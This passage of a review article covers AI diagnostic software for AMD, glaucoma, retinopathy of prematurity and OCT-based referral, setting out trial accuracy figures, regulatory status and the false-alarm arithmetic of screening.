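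A change control plan could worsen this problem by allowing more frequent updates, or reduce it by requiring tests on new patients for each update. Clinics could protect themselves by asking which software version each accuracy figure comes from, and by requiring the company to tell them before an update and share the test results.

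## How far have AI tools for other eye diseases come?

Software that checked for glaucoma and macular degeneration as well as diabetic retinopathy could catch some disease that current products miss. American clinics cannot yet buy an autonomous product that does this, but Australia allows iPredict for all three diseases. Singapore approved SELENA+ in 2019 for diabetic retinopathy and other eye conditions, according to Capobianco, Zeppieri and colleagues (2026), in *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers*. They caution that an authorisation lets a company sell a product for a stated purpose but does not show that patients benefit.

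### Age-related macular degeneration

Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) damages the centre of the retina in older people. In its early and intermediate stages, yellow deposits called drusen build up under the macula, usually with little effect on sight. Late disease takes two forms. In geographic atrophy, patches of the macula slowly waste away. In neovascular or "wet" AMD, abnormal vessels grow under the retina and leak, and central vision can fail within weeks. Injections into the eye can control the wet form if they start early. A screening test therefore has to find both late disease, for prompt treatment, and intermediate disease, for monitoring. Together these are called referable AMD.

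*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (Luo and Wang, 2026), the broadest summary of the evidence, pooled 14 studies of software that reads ordinary retinal photographs. The software had a sensitivity of 91% (confidence interval 86% to 94%) and a specificity of 93% (86% to 96%). In studies that compared software and people on the same images, the software found slightly less disease and raised slightly fewer false alarms. If human graders found 90 of 100 cases, the software would find about 88.

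Eight of the 14 studies used photographs from the same American trial, the Age-Related Eye Disease Study, which began in the early 1990s. The photographs are good and were graded carefully, but developers have reused them so often that the 14 studies provide far fewer than 14 independent tests. Only two of the 14 studies enrolled patients prospectively, and most of the 14 left out ungradable images. Specificity ranged from 66% to 100%, and the 100% came from a Chinese health-check chain whose customers had a median age of 42. Few people that age have drusen, so the result is a poor guide to how often the software would wrongly flag a 75-year-old.

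One company's results show how much the setting can matter. Alauddin Bhuiyan, the founder of iHealthScreen, led the study with the highest sensitivity in the meta-analysis, 99%, on photographs from the American trial. Optometry Today's *Scientists test AI system for detecting AMD* (2026) reports that when his company and two New York institutions later tested its iPredict-AMD product on 845 adults over 50, sensitivity was 90% and specificity 83%. At that accuracy, if 1,000 older people were screened and 100 of them had referable AMD, the product would find 90 cases and raise 153 false alarms. Software with the meta-analysis's pooled accuracy would raise 63 false alarms.

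iHealthScreen asked the FDA to clear its AMD product in May 2023, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2023). More than three years later, when the company won clearance for its diabetic retinopathy product, it was still working on clearance for AMD and glaucoma, Fierce Biotech reported. iHealthScreen's *Pivotal Trial of an Automated AI-based System for Early Diagnosis*, an entry in a trial registry, lists a study in primary care and eye clinics as still enrolling. The company wants the same product to predict who will develop late AMD. That is harder to prove than detection, because the researchers have to wait for the disease to appear.

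#### Scanning at home

The FDA has authorised an AI product for AMD, but it monitors the disease rather than diagnosing it. Notal Vision's Scanly is an OCT scanner that patients with wet AMD use at home. These patients need repeated injections, and doctors time each one partly by looking for fluid in the retina. Without a home scan, doctors can't see whether the fluid has returned between appointments.

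The patient looks into the device, which scans a small area at the centre of the retina. Software then marks the dark spaces that indicate fluid and estimates their volume. The decision record dated 15 May 2024, which Innolitics reproduces, limits the device to eyes already diagnosed with wet AMD. The company used the De Novo route, and the review took 343 days.

In the company's main study, where participants were 77 years old on average, 97% managed to scan themselves, and the average scan took 48 seconds, according to Ophthalmology Management. Retinal Physician reported that a five-week trial with 180 patients at seven American practices found the home device about as good as a clinic scanner at monitoring the disease. Five weeks is too short to show whether patients who scan at home keep more of their sight.

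Notal Vision avoided most of the problems that hold back AMD screening. Every user already has AMD, so there are no false alarms in healthy people, and the measurement can be checked directly against a clinic scan of the same eye.

### Glaucoma

Glaucoma gradually destroys the optic nerve, and people lose their side vision first, often without noticing. Lowering the pressure in the eye slows the damage but cannot restore lost sight, so early detection is valuable. Several teams report excellent accuracy in detecting glaucoma with AI. Cruz, Limaye and Christopher (2026), in *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*, cite a system with over 96% sensitivity and 97% specificity on retinal photographs, and a meta-analysis of 105 models with an AUC of 0.98 for photographs and 0.95 for OCT scans.

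Those figures depend on what the researchers counted as glaucoma. Cruz and colleagues note that the disease has no single agreed definition and that specialists often disagree about who has it. In a photograph, a grader looks at the cup, a pale hollow in the optic disc that enlarges as nerve fibres die. But some healthy people have large cups from birth, and an eye with a small disc can lose many fibres before the cup looks abnormal. To be confident, a doctor also needs a map of the patient's side vision, an eye pressure reading and, ideally, evidence that the nerve has changed over several years.

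Software trained on graders' labels of single photographs learns which optic discs look suspicious to graders. It can score almost perfectly against other labels of the same kind even if many of the suspicious discs are healthy. This may be why software scored higher on photographs than on OCT scans in the meta-analysis, although OCT directly measures the thickness of the nerve fibre layer.

Developers can avoid relying on graders' opinions by training software to predict, from a photograph, the layer thickness that an OCT scanner measured in the same eye. Cruz and colleagues call this a "machine-to-machine" approach, though a thin layer is not always due to glaucoma. Other teams train software on images of the same eye taken over time. Software that analyses tests of side vision can forecast a patient's later score to within about 1.5 to 2 decibels, the unit of that test. Many treated patients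 lose less than one decibel a year, so an error of this size could hide more than a year's decline.

Even with a perfect reference standard, glaucoma screening would produce many false alarms because the disease is uncommon. For example, 25 of every 1,000 people screened might have it, which is close to the rate of suspected cases graders found when they checked photographs from American diabetes clinics for other diseases.

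| Accuracy of the software | Cases found, of 25 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 22 or 23 | 97 or 98 | 19% |
| 96% sensitivity, 97% specificity | 24 | 29 | 45% |

The result in the first row would be respectable for diabetic retinopathy, but for glaucoma it means four needless referrals for every correct one. A specialist may have to repeat the side-vision test before ruling the disease out. A clinic could reduce needless referrals by screening only people at higher risk, such as those with an affected parent or sibling.

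### Retinopathy of prematurity

In babies born very early, the blood vessels of the retina have not finished growing. They can grow abnormally, scar and pull the retina away from the back of the eye, sometimes within weeks. Ophthalmologists examine at-risk babies repeatedly and treat severe cases with laser or injections. Many nurseries have no ophthalmologist nearby, but a nurse with a suitable camera could send photographs to software instead.

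The software has to recognise "plus disease", in which the vessels near the optic disc become wide and twisted. Because experts disagree about where plus disease begins, Brown and colleagues used the consensus of eight experts as their reference standard. Cruz and colleagues report that Brown's network matched or beat most of the individual experts. Later researchers turned the judgement into a continuous score, called i-ROP DL, which runs from 1 (no disease) to 9 (severe). One network traces the vessels and another classifies the pattern. The score corresponds well with an international committee's grades of how far the disease has spread and how advanced it is. It also lets a doctor see a baby's number rise from week to week before it reaches the level for treatment.

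There is less evidence that such software would work in a nursery. A cost study by Morrison and colleagues suggests that autonomous screening would be as effective as examination by an ophthalmologist and cheaper, but its results come from a model, not a trial of a working service. Cruz and colleagues write that nobody has yet shown these systems can meet the practical demands of places with few resources. All the autonomous eye products on the American market are for people with diabetes.

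A pivotal trial would be hard to run because few screened babies have disease that needs treatment. The IDx-DR trial included 198 people with the disease it was testing for. If one screened baby in 20 needed treatment, a trial with as many cases would have to enrol about 4,000 premature babies. A sensitivity of 87% would also be too low for a disease that can blind a child within weeks, although weekly photographs would give the software several chances to catch each case.

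### Reading OCT scans

OCT scans can show swelling and leaking vessels that a flat photograph misses. The best-known system for reading them came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system splits the task in two.

The first network maps the scan by assigning each point to one of 15 categories, which include the normal layers, signs of disease such as fluid, and faults in the image. People made its training data by colouring in scans by hand. Because this is slow, they coloured only about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans. The second network uses only the first network's map to recommend urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only, and to estimate the probability of several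 diseases. It was trained on the maps of 14,884 scans, each labelled with the diagnosis and referral that had proved right for the patient.

De Fauw and colleagues chose this design mainly because hospitals own different scanners. The same fluid can look different on two makes of scanner, but it has the same colour on the map. To adapt the system to a new make, developers need to retrain only the first network. A doctor can also see from the map what the recommendation is based on. For comparison, the team trained a single network to go straight from scan to recommendation. Its error rate was identical, so using the map did not reduce accuracy.

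They tested the system on 997 patients and determined the correct recommendation from each patient's later medical records, which showed how the disease had turned out. The system made the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of patients. Given only the scans, the best two of four retina specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, and chance could explain their differences from the system. The other two specialists and four optometrists did significantly worse than the system. When the experts could also see a photograph and the patient's notes, five of the eight did about as well as the system. The system sent no patient who needed urgent care to observation only.

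#### What happened outside the hospital

For years afterwards, Moorfields used the system only for research, according to *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, the protocol for HERMES, a trial that would test the system prospectively. British high-street optometrists increasingly own OCT scanners, and they refer many people to hospital unnecessarily. The trial compared the usual referral route with one in which hospital specialists read the scans remotely. Alongside the trial, the researchers ran the Moorfields system on similar patients.

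Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* that the system could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants (52%). Sharma and colleagues explain in the longer report, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway* (2025), that the system supported two makes of scanner, and even then 30% of the images were the wrong size or format. De Fauw and colleagues had made it easier to add a new scanner, but someone still had to add support for each make and file type that optometrists use.

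On the scans it could read, its sensitivity for any referral was 96% and its specificity 20%. Those percentages imply that it sent 28 of the 35 people who did not need a hospital appointment to one anyway. For urgent referrals, it did about as well as the optometrists and much worse than the specialists:

| Who decided that a referral was urgent | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Optometrists, usual route | 74% | 80% |
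| Hospital specialists reading scans remotely | 96% | 99% |
| Moorfields–DeepMind system | 74% | 90% |

*The rows cover different groups of patients, and only about 20 to 30 people in each needed urgent referral.*

Part of the shortfall arose because the system was given only the scan and applied fixed rules that tie each diagnosis to a referral. The specialists also knew the patient's history and wishes, and could decide that someone with a harmless or long-standing finding should stay with the optometrist. When Sharma and colleagues scored the system against its own rules, every referral it made was correct, but about three in ten of the very few people it cleared should have gone to hospital.

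The trial had better results for remote reading by human specialists. Of the 136 patients in the usual pathway, 24 were urgently referred unnecessarily, compared with one of the 158 whose scans specialists read remotely. The researchers estimate that remote reading had a net benefit of £992 per patient. A hospital with enough specialists to read scans could get that benefit now, so software would have to improve further on speed or cost.

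### Macular oedema and the uncertain cases

A narrower use of OCT, checking referrals for macular oedema, has done better. Screening graders can judge macular oedema only indirectly from a photograph, so many people they refer turn out not to have it. *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested software as a second check on these referrals in Hong Kong.

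The researchers first ran the software on 603 patients without letting it affect their care. It rejected 7.2% of the scans as ungradable and marked 4.4% of the rest as uncertain. Sensitivity was 98.8% and specificity 90.7%. They then randomised 276 people whom the screening programme had referred for suspected oedema. In one group, all the referrals stood, as in ordinary practice. In the other, the referral decision also took into account the software's report on an OCT scan.

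About 30% of each group had oedema. Ordinary practice referred everyone with suspected oedema, so 69.1% of its referrals were unnecessary, compared with 24.1% with the software. The published percentages imply that the new pathway would refer about 40 of every 100 people with suspected oedema, nine of them unnecessarily. The new pathway missed nobody with oedema, but only about 42 people in that group had it, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 92%.

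For ethical reasons, everyone in the trial eventually saw a specialist, so the trial could not measure waiting times. The announcement by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, CUHK (2026), nevertheless has "waiting time shortened" in its headline. Retina Today points out that the trial could not measure specialists' workload either. The result is still among the strongest for any AI eye test outside retinopathy screening, because the trial was randomised and compared the AI with a real service that had a known fault.

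Cheng (2026), in *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection*, reports that Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar system in a Vietnamese screening programme. Several Hong Kong hospitals had each trained a copy on their own patients' scans and shared only the adjusted numbers in the network, not the scans. The researchers then averaged those numbers. In Vietnam, the software sorted 1,473 scans from 753 people into positive, negative and uncertain, and ophthalmologists decided the 64 uncertain cases. Sensitivity was 91.8% and specificity 93.1%. The software was weaker at telling whether the swelling had reached the centre of the macula, which affects how soon a patient needs treatment. It wrongly classed about one in five of the milder cases as central.

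To estimate how uncertain software is about a scan, developers can train several networks, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and check whether the results disagree. Mistakes tend to be more common among the scans the software is least sure of. Suppose it misreads 60 of 1,000 scans, and the 50 it is least sure of include 25 of those mistakes. Sending those 50 to a specialist cuts the error rate on the remaining 950 from 6% to 3.7%. *RetinaGuard* (2026) cites work by Leibig and colleagues that found this effect in diabetic retinopathy. A clinic needs a specialist to review the uncertain cases. It should also ask how many there are and how accurate the software is with and without them, because software can look very accurate if it refers every difficult case.

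### Foundation models and general models

Most of the systems above needed thousands of expert-labelled images, and such labels barely exist for rarer diseases. Retinal foundation models partly overcome this shortage. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of unlabelled eye images, for example by hiding patches of each image and having the model fill them in. To do this well, the model must learn what vessels, layers and lesions usually look like. Developers then train it a little further on a small labelled set for one disease.

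Cruz and colleagues report that foundation models match earlier networks at detecting glaucoma, and that fewer than 2,000 labelled images can be enough to train them. They also report some evidence that these models perform better on images from new places. RETFound, one of the best known, can also help predict whether a person's second eye will develop wet AMD within a year. Other teams have adapted it to narrower tasks. In *Fine Tuning RETFound with Clinically Guided Foveal ROI for Automated DRIL Classification*, Chakrapani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained it to detect disorganised inner layers on OCT scans, which indicate likely visual outcome but which experts grade inconsistently. SLIViT applies the idea to three-dimensional scans. It learns from large collections of two-dimensional medical images and then needs far fewer labelled OCT scans, according to Houston Methodist, the Texas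 hospital group where one of its developers works.

Pretraining reduces the number of labels that developers need, but it does not improve the quality of those labels. If two specialists cannot agree on who has glaucoma, a foundation model adapted to their grades still learns from inconsistent labels, and researchers have no better way to score it than before.

General models, which handle text and images of every kind, can answer questions about an eye photograph without retraining. The meta-analysis of AMD software included one test of such a model, on 136 wide-field images from 76 patients at a Californian eye hospital. Its specificity, 66%, was the lowest of the 14 studies. The researchers ran that test between December 2024 and February 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. Newer models do not remove Luo and Wang's other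 concern, which is that a company can change a general model without changing its name, so a clinic may not be using the version that researchers tested.

These models are attractive mainly because they can combine an image with a patient's notes, symptoms and letter-chart result, which the Moorfields system could not do. The best evidence for this kind of help so far is the 2025 randomised trial of EyeFM, the eye-care foundation model that made ophthalmologists more accurate. Ophthalmologists made every decision in the trial and could reject bad suggestions, so it supports using such a model alongside a specialist but does not show how the model would perform in a clinic without one.

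### What set diabetic retinopathy apart

The networks for all these diseases are much alike, and so is their reported accuracy. The pooled figures for AMD, 91% and 93%, are close to the 94% and 89% for diabetic retinopathy in clinics. The larger differences are in medicine and in how health services work:

| Disease | Do experts agree on what counts as disease? | Do health services already screen for it? | Can treatment prevent sight loss? |
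|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | Largely, on established scales | Yes, in many countries | Yes |
| AMD | Largely, on established scales | Rarely | Yes for the wet form, less so for the others |
| Glaucoma | No | Rarely | It slows the loss |
| Retinopathy of prematurity | Partly, with disputes over plus disease | Yes | Yes |

Developers could train software to predict grades on an agreed scale with known risks at each level, and the FDA could judge the software against the same scale. Screening programmes supplied hundreds of thousands of photographs graded in their routine work, and a setting where the software could later be used.

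Retinopathy of prematurity has nearly all of these advantages, but AI tools for it still lag, which suggests that the number of patients matters too. Hundreds of millions of people have diabetes and need regular eye photographs, so a company can hope to recover the cost of a trial. Very premature babies are few, and a single missed case could cost a company far more than the product earns.

Payment was the last step for diabetic retinopathy, whose AI exam has a billing code and a Medicare rate. The home OCT scanner reached the market without a similar payment arrangement. A month after the scanner was authorised, Notal Vision's chief executive, Kester Nahen, said the company was still discussing coverage and payment with Medicare (Healio, *Notal Vision celebrates FDA authorization of AI-powered Scanly Home OCT device*, 2024).

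The cheapest way to screen for AMD and glaucoma may be to check the photographs that diabetic eye screening programmes already take, because the patients, cameras and staff are already in place. Luo and Wang think this could find some AMD earlier. But checking for more diseases produces more false alarms. If software checked one set of photographs for three diseases with 93% specificity for each, up to 20% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm, compared with 7% for a single disease. A programme that adds diseases would need higher thresholds for each, or people to check the alarms before patients are told. It would also miss most people with AMD or glaucoma, because they do not have diabetes.
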